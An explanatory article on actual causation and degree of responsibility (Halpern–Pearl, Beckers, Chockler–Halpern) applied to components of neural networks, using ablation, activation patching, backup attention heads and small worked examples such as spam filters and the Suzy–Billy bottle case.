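# Actual causation and degree of responsibility for components of neural networks

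## What does it mean to blame a component for a network's output?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and the events that brought it about, such as a stone hitting a window and breaking it. Lawyers and philosophers have long tried to define it, and since 2000 computer scientists have written several mathematical definitions. A related measure, the degree of responsibility, is a number from 0 to 1 assigned to each cause. Both apply to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. When the output is wrong or harmful, the people who run the network may want to know which of its parts produced it.

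To blame a component for a network's output is to claim that the output occurred at least partly because of what that component computed on that input. "Blame" is purely causal here, since a component has no intentions and commits no moral fault. The term comes from law and ethics because judgments of liability and moral responsibility depend heavily on actual causation (Hitchcock, 2021, *Pearl on Actual Causation*).

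### The network as a causal model

A component is any part of a network that one can intervene on separately, from a single neuron, which holds one number, to a whole layer. Current language models are mostly transformers, whose layers contain attention heads (which carry information from one word of the text to another) and MLP blocks (sets of neurons that process each position on its own). The number of components depends heavily on the choice of unit. For models of two to four billion parameters, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

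A structural causal model is a set of variables. Some get their values from outside the model, and these values together make up the context. Each of the others has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how a trained network fits this form. The input is the context. Each component's activation, the number or list of numbers it produces on that input, is a variable, and so is the output. The computation in each layer supplies the equations. For example, if a neuron takes x₁ and x₂ from the layer below and computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), that formula is its structural equation.

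These equations have a direction, unlike those of ordinary algebra. To intervene on h, we replace its equation with a constant, such as h = 0, and recompute everything downstream. The values of x₁ and x₂ don't change. The usual notation is do(h = 0).

Researchers who study neural networks have a large advantage over those in medicine or economics. McGrath and colleagues note that the researcher knows the causal model completely, down to each parameter, and can rerun the same case with as many interventions as needed. However, most of the variables have no obvious meaning. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) also points out that the model's equations determine what would happen under any intervention but do not specify what counts as a cause in a particular instance. Identifying the causes of an output therefore requires a definition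 of causation in addition to the model.

### Ablation, patching and the but-for test

Most experiments on networks rely, usually implicitly, on the common law's but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In Hitchcock's formal version, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y when X and Y actually have those values and Y would differ if X were set to some other value x′.

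The experimenter can run the test by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a neutral value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and checking whether the output changes. Another method, activation patching, copies in the same component's activation from a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing the activation of one component, say an MLP block, with the one saved from the Louvre prompt. If the model's score for "Rome" falls and its score for "Paris" rises, that block helped to determine the answer.

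The choice of second prompt also determines which components the experiment can detect. A patch from the Louvre prompt identifies components that respond to the landmark, while a patch from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt identifies those that respond to the language. The experiment can't detect components that respond identically to the original and second prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

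Networks produce graded scores as well as answers, so researchers usually report a difference:

effect of Z = Y(u) − Y(u | do(Z = z′))

Here u is the context, Z the component, z′ the replacement value and Y some measure of the output, often a logit (the raw score for a candidate next word, before the model converts scores into probabilities). Apart from its sign, this quantity is what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect of the ablation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), calls it an indirect effect because it treats the input as the cause and the component as an intermediate step between input and output.

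Hitchcock's definition depends on whether any alternative value of a component would change the outcome, whereas an ablation tests only one. A null result is therefore weaker evidence against causation than it looks, and the choice of replacement value can change the result.

### Circuits and thresholds

Testing components one at a time gives a list of effects, but interpretability researchers usually want something more compact, called a circuit. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, a set of components and the connections among them, that is said to carry out some behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as finding a minimal subgraph that is sufficient for the behaviour, meaning that the behaviour survives ablating every connection outside it. Heimersheim and Nanda remark, however, that researchers typically don't claim to have found the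 smallest such subgraph.

The usual procedure is to score all the components and then select a subset, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Researchers commonly use a threshold to make the selection. The ACDC algorithm, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) summarises it, removes connections one after another, measures the effect on the task, and keeps or discards each according to a cut-off the researcher chooses. Li and Subramani instead take the top-scoring components for each input (10 percent in their main analysis) and build the task circuit from those that appear in at least half of the per-input sets. According to *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025), which traces how a model processes idioms, a threshold set too high loses critical parts of the circuit, while one set too low lets in components that mattered only for the particular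 sentences tested.

The measured effects end up as a yes or a no for each component, although their sizes can be kept as scores. The BlackboxNLP task accepted either a yes/no for circuit membership or a number for each component, but the organisers turned the numbers into circuits of nine fixed sizes before grading them.

### Two units that each suffice

Lowering the threshold does not help when a component's measured effect is zero, and the effect can be zero even for a component that was plainly involved in producing the output. For example, an invented spam filter has two hidden units. Unit A is 1 if the message contains the word "free", and unit B is 1 if it contains several exclamation marks. The output unit marks the message as spam if A + B ≥ 1. A harmless birthday invitation has both features, so the filter marks it as spam.

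If we ablate only unit A or only unit B, the other still brings the sum to 1, so the network still mislabels the message as spam. By the but-for test, neither unit caused the mistake, although nothing else in the network could have caused it and setting both to zero removes it. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes act at once and each would have been enough.

In preemption, by contrast, one cause acts and prevents a sufficient backup from acting. Adding a strong negative connection from A to B builds this into the same filter, because B can then switch on only when A is off. For the invitation, A is now 1 and B is 0. The table gives the values of A, B and the output (1 for spam) in both versions.

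| Intervention | Overdetermination (A, B, output) | Preemption (A, B, output) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two filters give the same output in every row, including the joint ablation, so the output alone cannot distinguish them. Yet most people would describe them differently. In the overdetermined filter both units contributed to the mistake, while in the other A produced it alone and B was inactive. The difference is in what B actually did on this input, which the but-for test does not measure.

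Legal scholars have known about the problem for a century; Hitchcock traces it to a 1925 article. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats overdetermination and preemption as the two archetypal cases in which any test of one cause at a time fails.

The best-documented case in real networks resembles preemption. GPT-2 small, an early language model, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads known as name movers write much of the signal for that name into the output. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, about 11 percent, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage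 as the sum of the separate effects. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, where later layers restored about 70 percent of the score lost to ablations in the middle of the network. They asked whether the responsible component is then the layer that acted or the circuits that compensate, and suggested using actual causality to approach the question.

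These cases are less clear examples of preemption than the spam filter. Compensation is usually partial, so ablating the original component still has an effect, though a smaller one. Whether the compensating heads are idle before the ablation is also contested. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that heads already oppose each other in the intact model, and that all seven heads that fit its account on this task are counterweights. If so, those heads were already working against the answer, and ablating the name movers weakens that opposition. Others had interpreted the change as backup heads switching on. Weakened opposition would not strictly be preemption, but a small ablation effect would still be poor evidence of a small role.

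There is less evidence for strict overdetermination. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) warned that intervening on one component at a time would miss redundant causes, but also wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar effects tend to add up, so each makes some difference on its own. The more likely form is saturation, where either of two neurons drives a third close to its maximum and the other then adds very little.

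### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a component caused an output is a question about one run on one input, while which components carry out a behaviour, the question circuits are meant to answer, is about a whole class of inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with refusal. Suppose that changing some activation makes a model refuse harmful requests more often across a set of prompts. This average effect does not establish whether the same change would have produced a refusal on the one prompt with which a user got past the model's safeguards. Conversely, a change that would have worked on that prompt may have no effect on another.

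Li and Subramani measured how much of a task's circuit overlaps with the components that rank highest on an individual input. Across six tasks and five models, with one of their two scoring methods, the circuit contained a median of 88.6 percent of the highest-ranking heads and MLP blocks. For single neurons, the median was 3.9 percent. A list of the neurons that serve a task in general would therefore omit nearly all of those that scored highest on a given example, making it a poor starting point for an engineer investigating one bad output.

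Ablation effects do not sensibly divide an outcome among components, though they are the obvious candidate for measuring how much each one mattered. In the overdetermined filter, each unit's effect is 0, although the two units together account for the whole mistake. If the output unit had required A + B ≥ 2, ablating either unit would have removed the mistake, so each effect would have been 1 and their sum would have been twice the total.

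Three formal methods each handle at least one of these points better than the but-for test. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts a component as an actual cause if the output depends on it under some permitted setting of the other components. The degree of responsibility, from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, gives a cause the score 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that make the output depend on it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, is the average amount a component adds to the result across all possible orders of adding the components. Much of the evidence on how these methods perform comes from input features, pipelines of several models and small causal models, with little from inside large language models.

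## When is a component an actual cause of an output?

Under the but-for test, neither unit of the overdetermined spam filter is a cause. But if we first switch B off, the output depends on A. The filter then marks the invitation as spam when A is on and lets it through when A is off. The definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore requires the output to depend on the cause under some contingency, meaning a setting of other components that the experimenter imposes first.

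A definition of actual causation has to limit which contingencies are allowed, because an experimenter with enough freedom to choose them can make almost any component count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl published one set of limits in 2001, known as the original definition, and a stricter set in 2005, known as the updated definition. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced both with a simpler rule, known as the modified definition. The three definitions differ on which components are causes in some very small networks.

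### The three conditions

Every version needs a structural causal model, a context and an output event that either happened or did not, such as "the model refused". An experimenter who measures logits must turn them into such an event, for example "the right name had a higher logit than the wrong name".

The candidate cause, X = x, is one component with its actual value, or several components with theirs. It is an actual cause of the output event if it meets three conditions:

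- **AC1:** X = x and the output event both actually happened.
- **AC2:** the output event depends on X = x under a permitted contingency.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The versions of the definition differ only in AC2.

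In the original definition, AC2 has two parts. We choose a set W of variables to interfere with and let Z be the remaining variables, including X.

- **AC2(a):** for some values w and x′, the output event does not happen under do(X = x′, W = w).
- **AC2(b):** the output event does happen under do(X = x, W = w), and it still happens if we also hold any selection of the variables in Z at their actual values.

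AC2(a) applies the but-for test within the contingency, and w may include values that the variables never took. AC2(b) restores the candidate cause to its actual value and checks that the contingency has not created a dependence with no basis in what actually happened. The witness consists of the set W, its values w and the alternative value x′. Since W can be empty, any single component that passes the ordinary but-for test is a cause under all three versions.

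### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

In the standard test case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Most people judge that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not, although the bottle would have shattered without her throw.

The simplest model has one variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for the outcome, BS, with the equation BS = ST ∨ BT (∨ means "or"). Under the original definition, ST = 1 is a cause because, with W = {BT} and BT set to 0, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't. Unfortunately, the same argument with the names swapped makes Billy's throw a cause too. The equation is symmetric in the two throws, so no definition based on it can distinguish them.

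Halpern and Pearl therefore added two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the equations become:

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1 and BH = 0. Suzy's throw still passes with BT set to 0. For Billy, we set ST to 0, and AC2(a) holds because the bottle now shatters only if he throws. But AC2(b) fails, because if we keep Billy's throw, leave out Suzy's and return BH to its actual value of 0, nothing hits the bottle and it doesn't shatter. No other choice of W works for Billy either.

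Whether a component counts as an actual cause therefore always depends on the causal model used. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the situation.

The modified definition reaches the same result more directly. Its version of AC2 has a single part:

- **AC2(aᵐ):** for some set W and some value x′, the output event does not happen under do(X = x′, W = w\*), where w\* are the actual values of W.

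The experimenter may change the candidate cause but may only freeze other variables at their actual values. AC2(b) becomes unnecessary, since restoring X while the other variables keep their actual values reproduces the actual run. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because if BH is frozen at 0 and ST is set to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole. No choice of frozen variables makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws.

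*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses the modified definition because it is clear and requires less computation. The paper's algorithm lists every actual cause of an event. For the bottle shattering, it returns both Suzy's throw (ST = 1) and her rock hitting the bottle (SH = 1), so each step in the chain counts as a cause. A list of causes for a network's output can likewise include several components that pass along the same signal.

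### A main head and its backup

Suppose a main attention head M writes the answer into the output and, by doing so, silences a backup head K that would otherwise have written the same answer. Let R be 1 when the input contains what the backup head needs. Then:

K = R ∧ ¬M

Y = M ∨ K

On the actual input, M = 1, R = 1, K = 0 and Y = 1. The case has the same structure as the bottle example, with M as Suzy's rock hitting, R as Billy's throw and K as Billy's rock hitting.

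To apply the modified definition, the experimenter runs the network normally and saves K's activation, then runs it again with M ablated and the saved activation patched into K, so that the backup cannot respond. The answer disappears, which makes M = 1 an actual cause. Ablating M alone would have let K switch on and shown no effect. The backup head does not qualify as a cause, since K = 1 never happened and so fails AC1, while R = 1 fails AC2 because M supplies the answer regardless.

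Freezing the backup K differs from ablating it, because the neutral value used in an ablation may not be K's actual value on this input. The experiments on GPT-2 small that ablated the name movers and their backups together therefore used contingencies that the modified definition generally excludes. Freezing also preserves whatever the backup heads were doing, so there is no need to decide whether they were inactive or already suppressing the answer.

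### One cause or several

For the overdetermined spam filter, the original definition counts each unit as a cause, as most people would expect, because the output depends on A when B is set to 0 and on B when A is set to 0. The modified definition allows B to be frozen only at its actual value of 1, and changing A then has no effect. The mistake goes away only if both units are changed, so the cause is the pair A = 1 and B = 1. Halpern calls each member of the pair "part of a cause".

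| Network | Causes, original definition | Causes, modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough (A + B ≥ 1) | A; B | the pair {A, B} |
| Both units are needed (A + B ≥ 2) | A; B | A; B |
| A silences B | A | A |

The original definition lists the same causes for the first two filters, though an engineer has to disable both units in the first and only one in the second. The modified definition distinguishes these cases, which Halpern counts in its favour.

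A report based on the modified definition would therefore list sets of components, and it should include the witness for each. If the witness froze nothing, changing the whole set removes the output, so the set is a candidate for repair. If the witness froze other components, changing the set alone may not remove the output. For example, the main head is an actual cause by itself, but if an engineer removes only that head, the backup produces the same answer.

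There can also be very many sets. If 19 units vote on a label, with 17 for the winner and 2 for a rival, the original definition yields 17 causes, one for each supporting unit. The modified definition yields 24,310, because the smallest change that reverses the result is moving eight votes to the rival, so every group of eight supporters is a cause. Listing only the parts of causes brings the number back to 17. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021), Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause". That makes the list readable but loses the information about which components must change together.

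Even on that reading, the modified definition is stricter. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier versions, but the converse fails. For example, if the vote includes a third label that no unit chose, the original and updated definitions count the two units that voted for the losing label as causes of the winner's victory. The contingency moves eight of the winner's votes to the new label, leaving a count of 9, 2 and 8. If one dissenting unit then also switched to the new label, it would tie with the winner at 9. Under the modified definition, the dissenters are not even parts of causes. This difference matters a good deal for an image classifier with a thousand labels, since nearly always some label has no support.

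Graded activations cause a similar problem. In another of Halpern's examples, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Two neurons that contribute 100 and 60 to a unit with a threshold of 80 would behave the same way. Under the modified definition, only the larger contributor is a cause. Under the original definition, whether the smaller one is also a cause depends on what other values the larger could have taken. It is a cause if the larger could have contributed 50, for example, but not if the larger could only contribute 0 or 100.

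### Signals that went nowhere

Halpern and Pearl revised the original definition in 2005 because it could make a cause of something that had no influence at all. Suppose component X writes a signal that reaches the output only if a relay R is active, while component T can produce the output unaided:

Y = (X ∧ R) ∨ T

On the actual input, X = 1, R = 0 and T = 1. In the usual story for this equation, X loads a gun for R, who doesn't fire, and T shoots the prisoner with a different gun. X obviously did not cause the death. But if we set R to 1 and T to 0, the outcome depends on X, and AC2(b) does not rule out X as a cause because it never returns R to its actual value.

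*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) attributes the error to overly loose limits on contingencies. The updated definition requires the output to still occur when only some of the variables in W take their contingency values. If we set T to 0 and leave R unchanged, the output disappears even though X is active, so X no longer counts as a cause. The modified definition also excludes X, because when R and T are held at their actual values, T produces the output whether or not X is active.

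However, the modified definition fails on a small variation. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) lets T fire only if R does not, so T = ¬R. Everyone still acts as before, but setting X to 0 and R to 1 now saves the prisoner, because T does not fire and R's gun is empty. Neither change is enough alone, so X = 1 and R = 0 together are a cause of the death, and loading a gun that nobody fired is part of that cause. In a network, a head whose signal was never used could likewise count among the causes, because the relay that did not pass the signal on also controls another route to the output.

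### The obedient follower

In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour object that the modified definition also leaves out components it ought to include. In their example, a gang leader orders a follower to join in a murder. Both shoot at once, and either shot would have killed the victim. With L for the leader's shot, F for the follower's and Y for the victim's death, the equations are F = L and Y = L ∨ F.

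If the leader had not fired, the follower would not have fired either and the victim would have survived, so L = 1 is a but-for cause. The follower's shot is not a cause, because the leader's shot kills the victim anyway. Nor is it part of a larger cause, because the leader's shot alone meets AC2 and minimality rules out adding the follower's. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable". Supposing that the follower is only likely to obey doesn't help, because his shot is still not a cause when he obeys, and he doesn't fire when he disobeys.

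They report that Halpern accepts the verdict, and concede that it is correct for machines. If one component is stuck on and drives a second, and either alone is enough to produce the bad output, engineers call the first the root cause, and replacing it fixes the fault. Most uses of the definition on networks resemble this case more than the murder. Still, an engineer might want to know about the second component, because it may respond to a harmful signal that it should ignore, and something else could set it off on another input.

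One reply is to describe the mechanism in more detail. In his 2015 paper, Halpern models a forest fire with two sufficient causes, lightning and a dropped match, and adds variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. Freezing "the match alone" at 0 then makes the lightning a cause by itself. The same method works for the gang. If "the leader's shot alone" is frozen at 0 and the follower's shot is removed, the victim survives. This gives the intuitive verdict, but it also means that a modeller can obtain either verdict by choosing the variables. Halpern's other remedy is to discount abnormal contingencies. Rosenberg and Glymour argue that this undoes his solution to the bottle example, since the witness for Suzy's throw relies on an abnormal contingency in which Billy, an accurate thrower, throws and misses.

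### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

The most developed alternative is the philosopher Sander Beckers's account, which returns to the idea from the legal literature that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. A set of events is directly sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values all the other variables take. It is strongly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome through a chain of intermediate events, with each step directly sufficient for the next.

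In the definition that Beckers recommends in his 2021 paper, X = x causes Y = y if there is a set W of other events, all of which actually happened, such that:

- X = x and W are strongly sufficient for Y = y along some network of intermediate variables;
- for some other value x′, X = x′ and W are not sufficient along that network or any part of it.

A minimality condition like AC3 also applies. In the overdetermined filter, A = 1 guarantees the spam label whatever the value of B, and A = 0 does not, so A and B are each a cause on their own. The gang's follower qualifies for the same reason. None of these results requires a contingency with non-actual values. Beckers built twelve definitions by combining different notions of sufficiency and necessity. He proved that Halpern's modified definition is equivalent to one of them, while the original and updated versions are equivalent to none.

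His strongest evidence is six cases with the same equation, Y = (X ∧ R) ∨ T, in which X = 1 and T = 1. The cases differ only in the value of R and its connection to T. The table shows whether X = 1 is a cause of Y = 1, counting parts of causes as causes.

| How R and T get their values | R | Original | Updated | Modified | Beckers (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the context | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
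| R copies T | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T copies R | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both from the context | 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| R is the opposite of T | 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| T is the opposite of R | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under Beckers's definition, X is a cause exactly when the relay was active, which is what most people would want to know about a signal. Under the modified definition, whether X counts as a cause also depends on the wiring upstream, because the definition is based on the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the output. When R copies T, changing T is enough, so X is not a cause. When T is the opposite of R, one way to prevent the output is to change R and X together, so X is part of a cause. Someone planning a repair might prefer the modified definition, while someone reconstructing how the output came about should prefer Beckers's.

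His other main counterexample is less convincing. Five ranch hands vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first hand's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote yes and the other three vote no, so the outcome is yes. Intuitively, the two yes votes are the causes. Under the modified definition, only the first vote is a cause by itself, but all five are parts of causes, including the three no votes. Halpern shares the intuition and captures it by adding variables that record which clause of the rule decided the outcome.

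Beckers states that his definition picks out exactly the two yes votes without extra variables, but this appears to be a mistake. The first hand's yes and the three no votes together also guarantee a yes, whatever the second hand does. If the second hand votes yes, the first clause applies, and if it votes no, the second clause applies. Changing any one of the three no votes removes the guarantee, because a no from the second hand would then leave a majority against. Read literally, the definition therefore counts the three no votes as causes too. Neither approach reliably excludes components that worked against an output from its causes.

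The sufficiency approach has two further drawbacks for work on networks. Beckers shows that his definition sometimes counts a component as a cause even though the outcome would not depend on it under any intervention on the other variables. This happens when the component affects which intermediate state occurs but every such state leads to the same output. No combination of ablations and patches could confirm such a cause if only the output is measured. Sufficiency is also hard to satisfy when variables can take any real value, as activations usually can. Almost any component that feeds the output could change it if its activation were extreme enough, so a sufficient set would have to include nearly all of these components unless the modeller restricts their values, for example to "intact" and "ablated".

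*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) starts instead from the purpose of causal claims, which Beckers takes to be communicating and learning the structure of a causal model. In his new, nondeterministic models, an equation may allow several values instead of one. X = x is a cause of Y = y if Y depends on X in some structural simplification of the model. Simplifying a model means deleting an arrow between two variables that no other route connects. The equation that loses an input then allows every value it could have produced for at least one value of that input.

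In the model of the bottle with "hits" variables, deleting the arrow from BH (Billy's rock hits) to BS (the bottle shatters) leaves an equation in which the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits and may or may not shatter otherwise. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle might have stayed whole, so her throw is a cause. No permitted deletion makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw. The nearest equivalent in a network is to cut the connection from the backup head to the output and then ablate the main head.

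The new definition agrees with the 2021 one on every example in the earlier paper and corrects a fault that Beckers has since found in the 2021 definition. Suppose that only Billy throws, and that the model has a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, which it is. Suzy's failure to throw is then a cause of the shattering under the 2021 definition, but not under the new one. However, the rationale applies less well to networks than to ordinary science, because it depends on doubt about whether the causal model is right. Researchers have every equation of a trained network, so they face that doubt only when they replace the network with a simplified account of it, such as a circuit.

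## How is a degree of responsibility calculated?

All of these definitions classify components as either causes or non-causes. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, the original Halpern–Pearl definition makes each of the eleven votes a cause of the victory. It also makes each of the six winning votes a cause in a 6–5 election, although each of those votes clearly mattered more. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a number to express this difference. It is based on how far the contingency that reveals the cause departs from what actually happened.

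### Counting changes

The degree of responsibility of X = x for an output event is 0 if X = x is not an actual cause of the event. If it is a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must take non-actual values before the event depends on X. To find k, we look at every witness that satisfies AC2 of the original definition, count the variables in W whose imposed values differ from their actual ones, and take the lowest count. Variables frozen at their actual values add nothing.

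In an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before a given voter's switch would change the winner. So k = 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k = 0 for each voter on the winning side, so each has degree 1, while the five who voted for the loser have degree 0. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree is only 1/501.

The spam filters work the same way. If either unit is enough to trigger the spam label (A + B ≥ 1), each has degree 1/2, because the output depends on one only after we switch off the other. If the label requires both units (A + B ≥ 2), each has degree 1.

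Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. The voters' degrees sum to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 one, so a degree of 1/6 does not mean "a sixth of the blame". A degree of 1/2 means that the component is one change away from being critical, whatever the degrees of the other components. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that this makes degrees comparable across models, though the degrees ignore how many minimal sets a component belongs to.

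*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) cites two psychological studies as showing that the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. Legal liability may differ from the measure. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle simultaneously and either would have broken it, each child has degree of responsibility 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law may let the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay, because another wrongdoer's contribution does not reduce hers.

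### Responsibility as fault tolerance

Chockler and Halpern also used the degree of responsibility to check computer programs. Suppose a program must eventually reach a state with some property p. If only one of its states has p, that state has degree 1 for meeting the requirement. If three states have p, each has degree 1/3, and the program would still meet the requirement if any two of them lacked it. Many states with low degrees can mean that the program contains redundant states, or that the requirement is incomplete (for example, if p was meant to happen three times).

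A designer who wants a reliable system should therefore make sure that no component has a high degree of responsibility. For example, if an output needs C and also needs either A or B, then A and B each have degree 1/2, but C has degree 1, and the failure of C alone removes the output.

When the output is a mistake, this robustness makes the mistake harder to fix. A low score for a component, such as the 1/2 of each unit in the overdetermined spam filter, means that repairing that component alone won't be enough, not that the component was harmless.

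### Counting frozen components

Freezing a variable at its actual value does not add to k, which gives an odd result in cases of preemption. In the fuller model of the bottle, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw once we freeze BH (Billy's rock hits) at its actual value of 0. So k = 0 and Suzy's degree is 1, the same as if Billy had never thrown. Chockler and Halpern concede that this contingency may be unreasonable, because in it Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If we rule it out, we have to stop Billy from throwing instead, so k = 1 and Suzy's degree is 1/2.

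The literature is inconsistent on this point. The introduction to the 2004 paper gives Suzy 1/2 without qualification. Halpern later wrote that the degree is 1 only if the outcome directly depends on the cause, and it doesn't directly depend on Suzy's throw. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) defines k as the size of the smallest witness set. Read literally, this definition counts frozen variables as well as changed ones and also gives 1/2.

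For a main attention head with a silent backup, a degree of responsibility of 1/2 seems more useful than 1. If the score were 1, it could no longer be read as a measure of fault tolerance, because the network still works without that head.

The modified definition needs a different count anyway, since its contingencies never change other components and only freeze them. Woydt and colleagues give the rule from Halpern's 2016 book, *Actual Causality*:

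degree = 1/(|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of components in the cause, and |W| is the number that we freeze to expose it. Every component in the cause receives this score, which uses the smallest possible value of |X| + |W|. Halpern's book presents the rule under the heading "A Naive Definition of Responsibility", so he apparently does not consider it final.

For Suzy's throw, the cause has one member and we freeze one variable (BH), so her degree is 1/2, and we don't have to decide which settings are unreasonable. In the overdetermined filter, the cause is the pair of units and we freeze nothing, so each unit also has a degree of 1/2. We therefore can't tell an active duplicate from an idle backup by the scores alone, but we can by the list of causes and witnesses.

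The table applies both counts to several small cases. In the 17–2 vote, a tie counts as a failure to win.

| Case | Component | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | each unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both units are needed | each unit | 1 | 1 |
| 11–0 vote | each voter | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Main head with a silent backup | main head | 1, or 1/2 if the frozen setting is ruled out | 1/2 |
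| Gang leader and obedient follower | leader | 1 | 1 |
| Gang leader and obedient follower | follower | 1/2 | 0 |
| 17–2 vote with an unused third label | supporter of the winner | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 17–2 vote with an unused third label | dissenter | 1/9 | 0 |

Grading responsibility improves on the original definition's treatment of the gang. The leader's shot is critical as things stand, while the follower's becomes critical only if the leader doesn't shoot, and scores of 1 and 1/2 reflect that difference fairly well. However, the scores work badly for the 17–2 vote, where a unit that voted against the winning label scores 1/9, almost as much as the 1/8 of a unit that voted for it. Anyone who ranked components by this score would need to check separately which label each one supported.

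The modified count also has a weakness, because frozen components can dominate it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the correct name in GPT-2 small lost its lead only if we ablated all three name movers and froze all eight backup heads. Under the original count, two other heads have to change before any one name mover is critical, so each name mover has degree 1/3. The modified count also includes the eight frozen heads, so each name mover has degree 1/11, which mostly reflects the number of backups.

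### From one output to many

A degree of responsibility concerns one outcome in a known context. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame covers an agent who was unsure of the context, or of how the world works. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u)

Each situation consists of a causal model M and a context u. Pr is the probability the agent assigned to that situation, and dr is the degree of responsibility the action would have in it.

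In one example, ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner. One of them has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows who has which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thought that all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have degree of responsibility 1 but degree of blame 0, if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known, and calculate the blame from the probabilities a competent doctor would have assigned.

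If we replace the agent's possible situations with a set of inputs, the same sum gives a score for a component's general behaviour. Suppose that the overdetermined spam filter wrongly flags ten harmless messages. Five contain only the word "free", which activates unit A. Two contain only the exclamation marks that activate unit B, and three contain both. The averages are:

- unit A: (5 × 1 + 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.65
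- unit B: (5 × 0 + 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.35

Ablating only A would correct five of the ten messages, and ablating only B would correct two. Averaged over the ten messages, these effects would be 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, with neither unit credited for the three messages that activated both.

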